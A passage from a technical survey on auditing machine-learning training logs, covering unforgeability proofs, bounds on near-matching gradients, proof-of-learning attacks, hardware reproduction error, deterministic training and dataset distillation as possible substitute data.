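A simple calculation suggests why the test passes so easily. If the last digits were independent coin tosses, a table with n rows (one per weight) and m columns (one per example) would have full rank with probability at least 1 − 2^(m−n). LeNet5 has 61,706 weights, 1,706 more than MNIST has training images, so even with the whole training set in the table, the chance of failure would be below 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. Real gradients can depend on one another. For example, two identical records produce identical columns, and the test then correctly fails. It also fails whenever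 there are more examples than weights, so the one-weight model could never pass with two examples.

### What a pass leaves open

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a talk on the same work, Baluta presented the result as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes "beyond reasonable doubt". The theorem establishes only that if the real batch came from D, it was the logged batch. The calculation does not include data outside D. In a dispute over a novel, the auditor could add the novel's text to D and repeat the test. A pass would then rule out every batch that combines the novel with other examples from D, but not batches that combine it with undeclared data.

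The theorem also concerns exact equality between sums of gradients, whereas the log contains weights. The program computes new weights by multiplying the sum by η/k, where k is the batch size, and subtracting the result from the old weights, rounding as it goes. Suppose two sums differ in one entry by 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With η = 0.01 and k = 100, the corresponding weights should differ by 1.5 × 10⁻¹², too little to register in an ordinary 32-bit number near 0.1. Two different sums could therefore lead to the same saved weights. Rounding is very unlikely to hide the difference in all 61,706 entries at once, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

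Baluta also excludes floating-point numbers, which most training uses, because with them even reordering the examples in a batch could change the update. The certificate applies to a fixed-point version of the gradients, not to the arithmetic the developer ran.

Such a certificate is of little use to an auditor who accepts a small tolerance, because a batch that doesn't match exactly can still come close enough to pass. Baluta argues that auditors should insist on exact agreement. This is now easier to achieve because *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to repeat a graphics processor's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor without losing precision.

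Computation is a further obstacle for language models. The test requires the gradient of every example in D at the chosen checkpoint, which takes a full pass through the dataset. If the model saw each document once, certifying a single step takes roughly as much computation as the whole training run. The auditor can use a smaller pool, such as the logged batch and a few disputed texts, but then the certificate covers only that pool. The log must also contain the weights immediately before and after the step, and few logs include weights that often.

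To deny having used an example, a forger has to replace it at every step where it appeared, so an auditor can refute the denial by certifying just one of those steps. This applies only to the log's particular sequence of checkpoints. Baluta notes that a different sequence might still end in the same final weights.

### The volume of near-matches

Dixit, Hui and Saab, in *The Measure of Deception*, allow both a tolerance and data from outside the training set. Their ε-forging set for an example x* at the weights w contains every possible example x with

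‖∇f(w; x) − ∇f(w; x*)‖ ≤ ε

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An auditor's tolerance τ applies to the updated weights, so for a batch of one example ε = τ/η. A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ with η = 0.01 gives ε = 10⁻⁵.

They begin with linear regression, in which the model predicts xᵀw for an input x with d entries. The gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, so it points along the input or directly away from it. The input of a near-match must therefore lie within a narrow angle of the line through the original input. The sine of that angle is at most ε/A, where A is the length of the original gradient. The share of all directions that qualify shrinks like ε^(d−1). For each qualifying input, the label must also fall in an interval whose length is proportional to ε. Together these conditions give a volume of order ε^d. For inputs of length up to R and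 labels between −R and R, the fraction of the space that near-matches fill is at most

[√2 · d · √(d+1) · c^(d−1) / (√π · (d−1)²)] · ε^d / R²

Here c is a constant a little larger than 1/A. With d = 10, R = 1, A = 1, c = 1.5 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the fraction is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so drawing examples at random would effectively never produce such a set.

Yet anyone who knows the weights can write down members of this set without searching. The exact substitutes lie on curves with a simple formula, like y = x + 2/x in the one-weight model. These curves contain infinitely many points but have zero volume, as do the infinite families of substitute batches in narrow networks. Volume measures the chance that a blind search succeeds, not how hard it is for a developer to find a substitute by solving an equation. Adding a bias removes the other exact matches, as in the one-weight model, but the bounds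 for near-matches stay of the same order.

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Dixit and colleagues prove similar bounds, multiplied by the number of possible on/off patterns of the units. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Their bound of order ε^d also requires, as stated, that the original example activate every hidden unit, which is unusual with ReLU. Without that condition, the bound is only proportional to ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵, R = 28 (the length of an all-white MNIST image) and output weights of size 1, it is about 10²², which is uninformative because a fraction cannot exceed 1. Near-matches may still be very rare, because a close match has to activate largely the same units as the original, and the proof does not use this fact.

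### The general bound and its constants

The general theorem covers any sufficiently smooth loss and depends on how the gradient changes when the data change. At each point, an example can move in d perpendicular directions, and the gradient changes at a certain rate in each. For a chosen threshold rate γ, r is the largest number of these directions, at any point in the region under study, in which the gradient changes more slowly than γ. A larger r means there are more ways to alter an example with little effect on the update.

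The proof covers the region with about ε^(−d/2) small balls, up to a constant factor, each with radius proportional to √ε. Within a ball, the near-matches can extend a distance of order ε in the d−r responsive directions and √ε in the r unresponsive ones, so they fill a volume of order ε^(d−r) · ε^(r/2) at most. Multiplying by the number of balls bounds the total volume of near-matches at order ε^((d−r)/2).

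With the constants included, the fraction of the region that near-matches fill is at most

24^d · [Γ(d/2 + 1) / π^(d/2)] · (L/2γ²)^(d/2) · (γ²/4L)^(r/2) · ε^((d−r)/2)

where L limits how quickly the response rates change from point to point, and Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. The table evaluates this for data with 784 entries, ε = 10⁻⁵ and L = 1. The values of γ and r are illustrative.

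| Case | Upper bound on the fraction |
|---|---|
| γ = 1, r = 0, one example per batch | 10⁻³⁴³ |
| The same with γ = 0.1 | 10⁴⁴¹ |
| The same as the first case with r = 392 | 10⁵¹⁹ |
| The same as the first case with one example replaced in a batch of 100 | 10⁴⁴¹ |

Only the first bound is useful to an auditor. A tenfold change in γ turns the bound from an astronomically small fraction into a number above 1, which is meaningless as a limit on a fraction. The factorial also grows so quickly that, for a fixed ε, the bound eventually rises as the data gain more dimensions. The theorem's guarantee concerns the limit of very small tolerances, but an auditor can't choose a tolerance smaller than the reproduction error.

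γ and r are also hard to determine for a real network. Dixit and colleagues show that r = 2 for linear regression on a suitable region, but acknowledge that r may be difficult to control in general. The choice of region matters a great deal. Where a regression model already predicts the label exactly, the input and label can change together so that the prediction stays correct. The gradient then stays at zero, and nearly every direction is unresponsive.

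The extension to batches treats m replaced examples as a single point with md entries. Since each replacement matters less in a larger batch, the bound for fixed m grows with the batch size B like B^((md−r)/2). Once B is large enough, any example in the region can replace one other example. Replacing more examples also gives a developer more freedom, because r is at least md − n when md exceeds the number of weights n.

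### From rare to detectable

Dixit and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to rely on "highly atypical data points", which an auditor could find by testing whether the logged batches follow the natural distribution of the data. That conclusion doesn't follow from the bounds, which only limit the probability that an ordinary example is a near-match. To detect substitutes this way, the auditor needs to know how often near-matches look ordinary.

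An ε-forging set can have a tiny volume and still contain natural-looking data. It includes the original example and a copy with a sufficiently small change to one pixel, both of which would pass any test of whether they look like natural data. A tiny volume isn't a sign of oddness, since recognisable digits also occupy a minute part of the space of possible images. The important question is whether the near-matches overlap with the natural images, which the volume of each set doesn't determine.

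The probability bounds account for the distribution of the data, but only if its density varies gently. They contain a factor e^(L_g·D), where D is the width of the region and L_g limits how steeply the logarithm of the density changes. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, centred in a region of width 1, this factor is e⁵⁰⁰⁰. Natural images are probably concentrated near a thin surface within the space of all images, which would make the density even steeper. Dixit and colleagues leave data on such surfaces to future work.

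Some ordinary data are known to make good substitutes. *zkUnlearner* considers replacing an example with its nearest neighbour of the same class, and finds that this works very well when the neighbour is a "gradient replica", one that produces almost the same gradient. Choosing batches by publicly verifiable randomness does not help, because a random batch can also contain a replica. The paper's defence has the developer prove how similar each example's update is to that of the data to be forgotten, so that an auditor can flag suspicious cases. Because it compares gradients, this defence would work even if the images looked entirely normal, but an honest dataset may also contain replicas.

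Examples that the model has already learned are another source of substitutes. In a batch of 100, with η = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻⁷, one example can replace another if their gradients differ by no more than 10⁻³. Any two examples whose gradients are shorter than half of that can therefore replace each other, whatever they depict. A classifier that fits its training data closely may have many such examples. The developer would still have to explain the earlier steps, when the model was learning from the example and its gradient was larger. With very large batches, the developer may be able to explain even those steps using ordinary data, because the average gradients of independent batches converge, as Thudi and colleagues showed.

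The argument for detection is strongest early in training, when batches are small and the example is distinctive. An ordinary near-match may not exist then, and one that a developer constructs may look visibly strange. But Dixit and colleagues don't specify a test. A single odd image barely changes the statistics of a large batch, so the auditor would have to examine examples individually. Web text contains many garbled pages, so a test strict enough to catch every oddity would also flag honest developers. A developer who knew the test could search for near-matches that pass it, and no theorem yet shows that such a search must fail.

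### What an auditor can certify

Of the two results, only Baluta's gives an auditor something to compute for a particular log. The volume bounds require values of γ, r and L that hold throughout a region of possible data, and an auditor can't get those values from a checkpoint. The bounds are a reason to doubt that a developer would find a substitute by luck, but they can't be used to certify a step.

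An auditor who holds the weights from before and after a step could use Baluta's test to conclude that the logged batch is the only one that fits, provided that every example in the real batch came from a named pool and that exact fixed-point arithmetic describes the update. All histories in the identified set with those checkpoints then agree on that step. For an exclusion claim, the auditor must include the disputed data in the pool and certify a step at which the developer is alleged to have used them. The test can't show that the developer used nothing outside the pool, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

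## Experiments: does substituted data survive a replay of the log?

Near-matches to a real batch exist in theory, but only experiments can show whether a developer could find one. These experiments compare the reproduction error that remains when an auditor repeats an honest step with the error a substitute batch produces at the same step. If the substitute's error is much larger, a replay check with a well-chosen tolerance will catch the substitution.

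### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues introduced the replay check so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it, and so that a company that pays outsiders to do part of its training could confirm that the work was done. They assumed that a thief has the final weights, and perhaps the training data, but not the log of checkpoints, batch indices, data signatures and settings. The owner encrypts that log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp, so that nobody else can present it as theirs. To save computation, the auditor replays only the largest few updates from each pass through the data.

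The scheme assumes that making a false log takes at least as much computation, on average, as honest training. Jia and colleagues give two reasons. First, a thief who works backwards from the final weights must find each earlier checkpoint by solving an equation that contains the gradient at those unknown earlier weights. Testing even one candidate requires a gradient computation, so a backward step takes at least as much computation as a forward one. Second, the thief can't expect to reproduce the original run by chance. If the rounding noise at each step is independent and has entropy H (roughly, the logarithm of the number of ways it can turn out), a run of T steps has entropy TH, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with T.

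The same noise is why the auditor has to check individual steps. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. They divided the resulting error by the distance between two independently trained models. The ratio was about 0.001 for single steps but 0.955 for the full run, so repeating the whole run produced a model almost as far from the original as one trained independently. Switching on the software's deterministic operations lowered the full-run ratio to 0.569 but reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and it brought no improvement for the larger ResNet-50.

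A tolerance anywhere between 0.001 and 1 would thus accept honest steps and still distinguish unrelated models. That range turned out to allow too much error. Jia and colleagues suggest, as one rule of thumb, setting the tolerance at the average size of a few updates, which allows an error as large as the step being checked.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier attempt at a false log worked only with settings that the auditor would normally control. They then produced false logs that passed the original check using a small fraction of the computation needed for training. Some passed even when the auditor replayed every step, because a fixed tolerance was too loose. Others passed when the auditor followed the original rule of replaying only the largest updates, because a developer who knows the rule can predict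 which steps the auditor will replay.

Adjusting the tolerance may not repair the check. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, for any chosen share of honest steps there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. There is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted false steps below any chosen limit. If the second tolerance is smaller than the first, no tolerance can do both jobs. Nobody knows how to calculate either value for a real training run, because they depend on how noise behaves at each step on particular hardware and software.

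As a practical improvement, Fang and colleagues let the tolerance shrink with the step. If g is the logged update and g′ the recomputed one, the auditor accepts when

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but it is a loose test of the data. It only requires the difference g − g′ to be shorter than both g and g′, so the two updates can point almost 60° apart. The rule is good at exposing checkpoints that aren't connected by any training, but a batch of different data could satisfy it by pushing the weights in roughly the right direction.

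A proof that the scheme is secure would also have to show that someone who has the final weights still needs a lot of computation to produce a genuine training run that ends at them. Deep networks have many different sets of weights that fit the data well, and optimization theory has not settled whether knowing one of them reduces the computation needed to reach it. Fang and colleagues conclude that a formal proof is not currently possible.

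The experiments give some reason for optimism. ResNet-20 models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order ended about 71.5 apart. That is nearly as far apart as two unrelated vectors of the same length would be (about 78, for a length of about 55.5). Attempts to steer a fresh run towards a given set of final weights failed. The false logs that worked therefore contained steps that no real training had produced. The failed attempts don't rule out a better method, though.

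The computation needed to forge a training record offers little protection in an audit of training data, because a developer who wants to hide some of the data has already done the real training run and has the real checkpoints. The developer only has to falsify the list of batches. Proof-of-learning was meant to establish who trained a model, and a developer who did train it can still lie about its data.

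Passing a tolerance test therefore doesn't single out one history. With the original tolerance, the identified set even included histories in which the log's holder had never trained the model. An auditor who wants a smaller set needs to know how tight the tolerance can be before genuine logs fail the test.

### How large the reproduction error is

Suliman and colleagues tested replay on four models, trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.01. They logged each training run, then loaded each checkpoint and repeated the next update with the logged batch. They measured the distance between the repeated result and the logged one, did this ten times, and kept the largest distance.

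The results varied even on a single machine. Before training starts, the software times several ways of carrying out an operation and picks the fastest, a process called auto-tuning. Its choice can differ from one run to the next, which changes the order in which the processor adds numbers.

The number format matters more. The usual format, float32, uses 32 bits per number. Float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, with 10 bits for the digits after the leading one in float16 and 7 in bfloat16. Developers often do much of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format for speed, which is called mixed precision. In float32, the errors ranged from about 10⁻⁸ for the digit classifier LeNet to at most 10⁻⁶ for a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The largest errors in mixed precision were as follows.

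| Model and data | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, colour photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Changing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the float32 errors by at most a factor of ten. Suliman and colleagues also found no link between model size and the size of the float32 errors. The transformer had about a ninth as many weights as VGGmini but larger float32 errors.

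In the float16 column, by contrast, the error rises with every increase in model size. This would happen if each weight had a similar error, since the distance between two sets of n weights would then grow with √n. Dividing these errors by √n gives between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the three larger models, although the largest has 93 times as many weights as LeNet. Four models are too few to establish a law, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a tolerance measured on a small model will suit a large one.

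Suliman and colleagues then moved the LeNet logs between two types of graphics processor, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100:

| | Same processor type | Different processor type |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning off | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Turning auto-tuning off removed the error on the original type of processor but made the error on the other type ten times larger. With auto-tuning off, each type follows a fixed procedure, but the two procedures may differ. Badash and colleagues give the example of a single operation that returns 0 on one recent NVIDIA processor, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100.

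### How close substitute batches come

Using the same models, Suliman and colleagues tested the published data forging methods, which search the rest of the training data for replacements. The results depended mainly on how much of the batch had to change.

Replacing the whole batch produced an error at least four orders of magnitude larger than the largest reproduction error, for every model in both float32 and float16. In bfloat16 the gap shrank to two orders of magnitude, probably because the reproduction error grew rather than because the substitutes improved. For LeNet, the reproduction error was several thousand times larger in bfloat16 than in float32. Suliman and colleagues put the errors of existing methods for finding substitutes at around 10⁻². With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by 0.01, so the error of these methods can be about as large as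 a typical training step.

Thudi and colleagues, who devised the first of these searches, had argued that different data can produce weights so similar that a computer with finite precision would store them as identical. Their theorem allows this when batches are large enough, but when the search had to replace a whole batch, the resulting weights were not nearly that similar.

Hiding one example is much easier, because the developer can leave the rest of the batch unchanged. In float32 with batches of 2,000, the error from replacing one example was between one and nearly five orders of magnitude larger than the noise. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise and otherwise about ten times larger, so an auditor can't reliably use it to detect the replacement.

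The model's loss on the hidden example explains much of this variation. Replacing an example the model had already learned usually left a small error, as expected from its small gradient. Early in training, when the loss is usually high, the searches often found no suitable replacement. Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between the visual similarity of two digit images, measured by the distance between them, and the error from swapping them.

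Since a denial requires a replacement at every step where the example occurs, including the early ones, an auditor who replays the whole log should have a good chance of catching at least one bad replacement. Replaying only a random sample of steps is much less likely to catch one. Suppose an example occurs once in each of 20 passes through the data, and the auditor replays 1% of the steps at random. The chance of replaying at least one altered step is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The auditor also can't go straight to the altered steps, because the false log no longer shows where the example was.

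These measurements cover only searches through existing data. Suliman and colleagues also constructed substitute batches with errors near 10⁻⁷ by solving equations, but this did not guarantee that the results were valid images. The large gaps are good evidence that the known searches fail, but a better method could close them.

### The dispute over tolerance

According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and her co-authors allow no error. Training is a fixed sequence of calculations, so an auditor who has the original random seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the logged weights, and any difference suggests tampering. Under this rule the published substitutes fail, however small their errors.

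Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is possible under those conditions, and their own results with auto-tuning off confirm it. They object that an auditor often won't have the original hardware. They accept that a strict rule may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models, but consider it unrealistic as a general requirement.

In their example, an honest developer trains LeNet on a V100. The auditor measures a reproduction error of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and uses that as the tolerance. When the auditor replays the V100 log on the RTX 4090, the difference can reach 10⁻⁷ with auto-tuning on and 10⁻⁶ with it off. Either difference would lead the auditor to reject the log even though every entry is true, as would a tolerance of zero.

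The auditor could raise the tolerance to 10⁻⁶. The honest log would then pass, and a log with whole batches replaced would still fail, because those replacements produce errors of at least 10⁻⁴ for this model. But replacing a single example can produce an error of only about 10⁻⁷, ten times the original noise, which would also pass. The wider tolerance is adequate for a claim about the whole dataset, but it weakens the evidence that the developer excluded one record.

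The two sides therefore disagree more about what an auditor can demand than about arithmetic. If a developer knows before training that an audit will follow, the auditor can require deterministic settings and a full description of the hardware and software. A tolerance of zero is then reasonable while someone can still run that system. For an old log made without such preparation, some tolerance is unavoidable, and the auditor should measure it on the same pair of processor types.

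Exact agreement rules out near-matches, but not a different batch that gives exactly the same result. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report in *OpGuard* that software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt large training runs without anyone noticing until much later. An honestly kept log of such a run could contain a step that nobody can reproduce, even on identical equipment.

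### Making training repeatable

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) makes different processors agree exactly by recording how numbers were rounded, so the auditor needs neither a tolerance nor the original hardware. The developer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. This usually erases the small differences between processors, but not when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. In decimal terms, if one processor computes 0.4999999 and another 0.5000001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 and 1. The developer therefore records the direction of rounding in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

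With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and when fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million weights). When rounding was used without the record, the runs diverged. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is the greater burden. Training ResNet-50 required at least 91 megabytes of rounding records per step, or about 7 terabytes over its 100 passes through the data, for a model that fits in less than 100 megabytes. Nearly all of the records were unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step, but the developer couldn't tell in advance which values those would be.

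A dishonest developer could also choose the rounding directions to suit some purpose. With n doubtful values, there are up to 2ⁿ possible models. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that all of them come from the declared data and settings, so the developer couldn't use this freedom to bring in undeclared data.

Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to resolve. If the developer and the auditor have both run the training, they can compare hashes of their checkpoints instead of the weights. They can then use binary search to find the first step where their results differ, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 80,957 steps.

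Donaghy and colleagues made the arithmetic itself identical when they trained OPEN-1B. They distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of machine. Reproducibility required them to remove several sources of disagreement:

- **Order of addition.** Every processor adds the numbers in a sum in the same fixed order.
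- **Combined operations.** Some hardware computes a × b + c with one rounding and some with two, so the software always uses two.
- **Very small numbers.** Apple's graphics processors treat values extremely close to zero as zero, so every other processor has to do the same.
- **Random numbers.** Each random value depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, however many processors share the work.

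The software also keeps the batches in the same order on any number of processors, so an auditor with one device can compute each processor's share of a step in turn and reproduce the cluster's result exactly.

This is slower than ordinary software, which trained the same model 6.8 times faster on eight processors and 5.2 times faster on 48. The gap narrowed largely because a slow network held the ordinary version back, so the penalty might stay higher on a better network. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit arithmetic, and the final loss differed from that of a 16-bit version by about 0.2 (at a loss of about 2.6).

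Auditing is slow too. At the speed they measured, a single data-centre processor would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years for the whole run. They propose sharing the work among many volunteers.

Donaghy and colleagues write that a bitwise check guarantees that the model "was trained exactly as declared". The check removes the tolerance that all the published substitutes rely on. But the guarantee assumes that nobody can find a different batch that produces exactly the same result, and it covers only the steps that someone has replayed.

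Determinism on one type of hardware has less overhead and is becoming common. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, describes a bitwise-deterministic mode. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work in which fixing the order of addition reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% when running a finished language model. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made an entire frontier training system deterministic. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) aims for the same consistency in reinforcement learning when developers divide the work among processors in different ways.

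These systems meet Baluta's conditions while the original type of hardware is available, but they don't by themselves help an auditor who has another type. The kind of emulation Badash and colleagues developed might help, though an auditor would need to reproduce every operation in a training step, not only the matrix multiplications. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results across three generations of NVIDIA processors, but only for some layers in a finished model, not for training.

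An auditor without the developer's software is in an even weaker position, because comparing losses may be the only practical test. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion weights on 168,574 clinical questions and answers, using two software systems that shared no code. Over 42 measurements, the two systems' losses on held-out text differed by an average of 0.134%. Such close agreement suggests that both systems followed the same recipe, but Tran and Dang caution that two different models can have the same loss.

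They also found that the two systems had at one point mistakenly formatted the same clinical text differently before training. This shifted the loss by 0.15, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic errors did. A log that names the right dataset but leaves out the formatting can therefore fail a replay even if nobody substituted any data, so the log has to contain the exact tokens that the model received.

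### From small models to frontier training

Suliman and colleagues measured substitution errors in models with up to 5.7 million weights. OPEN-1B has about 280 times as many, and frontier models are larger still. Frontier developers divide each training step among thousands of processors, often in 16-bit or lower precision, which probably increases the noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a finished model's predictions were generally less stable on four processors than on two, and that 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation. When checkpoints are far apart, errors also accumulate over the many steps the auditor has to repeat before comparing any weights.

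More noise doesn't necessarily make forgery easier, because the substitute's error may also grow as models get larger. The difficulty depends on the ratio of error to noise, and experiments on small models can't establish that ratio for a large one. A language model also sees most of its text only once, so a developer would have to disguise a document at a single step instead of at every pass, but the model's loss on the document might still be high at that step.

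The clearest concern is that a large batch could hide a small substitution. A typical OPEN-1B batch contains 1,152 stretches of text, so each influences the update less than a tenth as much as one example in a batch of 100. In the bfloat16 experiments, replacing one example in 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise, and in float32 the noise hardly changed with batch size. If both findings hold for large language models, an auditor who replays a bfloat16 run on different hardware usually could not tell whether the developer had replaced a single document. The auditor could still detect the replacement of a large part of the batch. In OPEN-1B, where honest replays agree exactly, even one replaced document should cause a visible mismatch.

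## Experiments: synthetic data built to match gradients and trajectories

The published data forging methods choose their replacements from existing examples. Dataset distillation creates new examples instead. It aims to compress a large dataset into a few synthetic images, so that a network trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the original data. Many distillation methods adjust the pixels until the synthetic images change a network's weights in much the same way as the real ones. They therefore show how different two datasets can be and still produce similar training.

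### Matching single gradients

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, begin with a few synthetic images per class, which can be random noise, and an untrained network. They compute the gradient of the loss on real images and on synthetic images, then alter the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer. Next they train the network briefly on the synthetic images and repeat the process. They also restart many times from new random weights, so that the images don't suit only one network. For real data T and synthetic data S, they choose S to minimize the average, over starting weights, of

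Σₜ D(∇L_S(wₜ), ∇L_T(wₜ))

Here L_S and L_T are the average losses on the two datasets, wₜ is the network's weights after t steps, and D measures how far apart the gradients are. A new network trained on one synthetic image per digit reached 91.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.6% when trained on the whole dataset. With fifty images per digit, it reached 98.8%.

For each unit in the network, the measure D adds 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the real and synthetic gradients, so it compares only their directions. A synthetic gradient twice as long as the real one can count as a perfect match, although it would move the weights twice as far and fail an auditor's replay check.

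*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) points out that if the gradients match, training follows the same trajectory. That holds for exact matches, which a handful of images can rarely achieve. The network that Zhao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 320,000 weights, by a count from its published design. Ten synthetic colour images have 30,720 adjustable values, so an exact match at a single step would involve about ten times as many equations as unknowns. Five hundred images have about 1.5 million values, which could be enough for one step, but the same images have to match the gradients at every step and from every starting point.

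### Matching longer stretches of training

Small mismatches add up when a network trains on the synthetic images for many steps. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore match longer stretches. They first train 200 networks on the real data and save a checkpoint after every pass, which gives them something like 200 training logs without the batches. From a saved checkpoint w_t, they train for N steps on synthetic images and compare the result, ŵ_{t+N}, with the checkpoint that the original network reached after M real steps. They adjust the pixels and the learning rate to minimize

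‖ŵ_{t+N} − w_{t+M}‖² / ‖w_t − w_{t+M}‖²

where M is much larger than N. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of new networks trained only on the synthetic images.

| Images per class | Gradient matching | Trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 44.9% | 65.3% |
| 50 | 53.9% | 71.6% |
| 5,000 (all the real images) | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Cazenavette and colleagues also measured how close training on synthetic images could bring a network to the weights it would reach after many steps on real data. Images optimized to match single training steps did worse as the number of real steps grew, while images optimized to match long stretches of training came much closer.

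The distillation objective is roughly the square of the relative error that Choi and colleagues proposed for replay checks. A value of 0.01 means that the synthetic run missed the real checkpoint by a tenth of the distance travelled. An honest replay with a reproduction error of 10⁻⁷, on a step that moves the weights by 0.01, has a value of 10⁻¹⁰. Distillation doesn't aim for such precision. It also uses fewer steps than the real run and a different learning rate, and an auditor could check both against the settings in the log. These experiments are therefore not evidence that synthetic data can pass a step-by-step replay.

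These experiments are more relevant when an auditor has only the starting and final weights. Jia and colleagues found large errors when they repeated whole runs. An auditor who has to tolerate errors that large can't reject a synthetic dataset merely because it leads to slightly different weights.

Later work has improved accuracy more than it has improved the agreement between weights, so it has made synthetic data more useful without making false logs more convincing. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes several methods that smooth the recorded trajectories to make them easier to follow, including one that replaces the jagged path of gradient descent with a straight line. In *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023), a network trained on 10,000 synthetic images reached 85.5% accuracy, slightly more than with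 the 50,000 real images in CIFAR-10. *TGDD* (2025) can work with a single recorded trajectory. It uses the checkpoints to compare how networks represent real and synthetic images, and doesn't require the weights to agree.

### Synthetic data in an honest log

Distillation creates a different problem for exclusion claims. A developer could distil a collection of images and train a new model on the result. The training log could be accurate and replay exactly, and no batch would contain any of the original images. The developer could then truthfully claim that those exact images were excluded. A claim that also covered derived material would be false, but the log wouldn't show it. An auditor who looked at the batches might still be suspicious, because heavily distilled images tend to look abstract.

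The synthetic images may also retain traces of their source. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, tested what an outsider could learn from a published synthetic dataset. Their method has three stages:

1. It infers the distillation algorithm and the network's architecture from the way the loss falls when a network trains on the synthetic images.
2. It trains a local copy of that network and uses the copy's internal outputs, together with similar public data, to judge whether a given image was in the original dataset.
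3. It uses an image generator, guided by the local copy, to produce images like the originals.

Chen and colleagues report success at all three stages, but their test for the last is loose. They count a generated image as a recovered member of the dataset if the original model puts it in the intended class. A convincing new picture of a cat could pass without resembling any particular training image. The membership test is more relevant to an exclusion claim because it concerns specific images, but the auditor must already have the disputed images to use it.

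### Text chosen to imitate a fine-tuned model

Text is harder to distil because tokens can't be adjusted gradually. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent methods for generating synthetic text still need a real dataset, and it selects existing text instead. Its method takes a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and searches public text for passages whose combined updates point from the first set of weights towards the second. The fine-tuned model supplies any labels the passages need.

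In the main tests, Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. A GPT-2 model trained this way to sort news stories by topic reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for randomly chosen passages and 88.3% for the real training data. On a harder task with 14 categories, the gap between the selected passages (59.9%) and the real data (88.0%) was wider. They also tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The selected passages gave 2.30, random passages 3.31 and the real data 2.01.

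Morris and colleagues conclude that their method recovers essential information about the fine-tuning data. Judging by their own measures of similarity, this information seems quite general. In the Llama test, vocabulary overlap with the real data was about 85% for both selected and random passages, and a measure of distance in meaning was 1.329 for one and 1.331 for the other. For a smaller Llama model, taking the passages with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as the full method (2.63 against 2.61).

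A model can therefore behave close to the way the original does after training on text that is hardly more like the real data than a random sample. This is a reason not to infer a dataset from a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about logs, because Morris and colleagues compared the models' performance, not their weights, and trained on the selected text for up to 100 passes instead of the original three.

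### Recovering examples from a gradient

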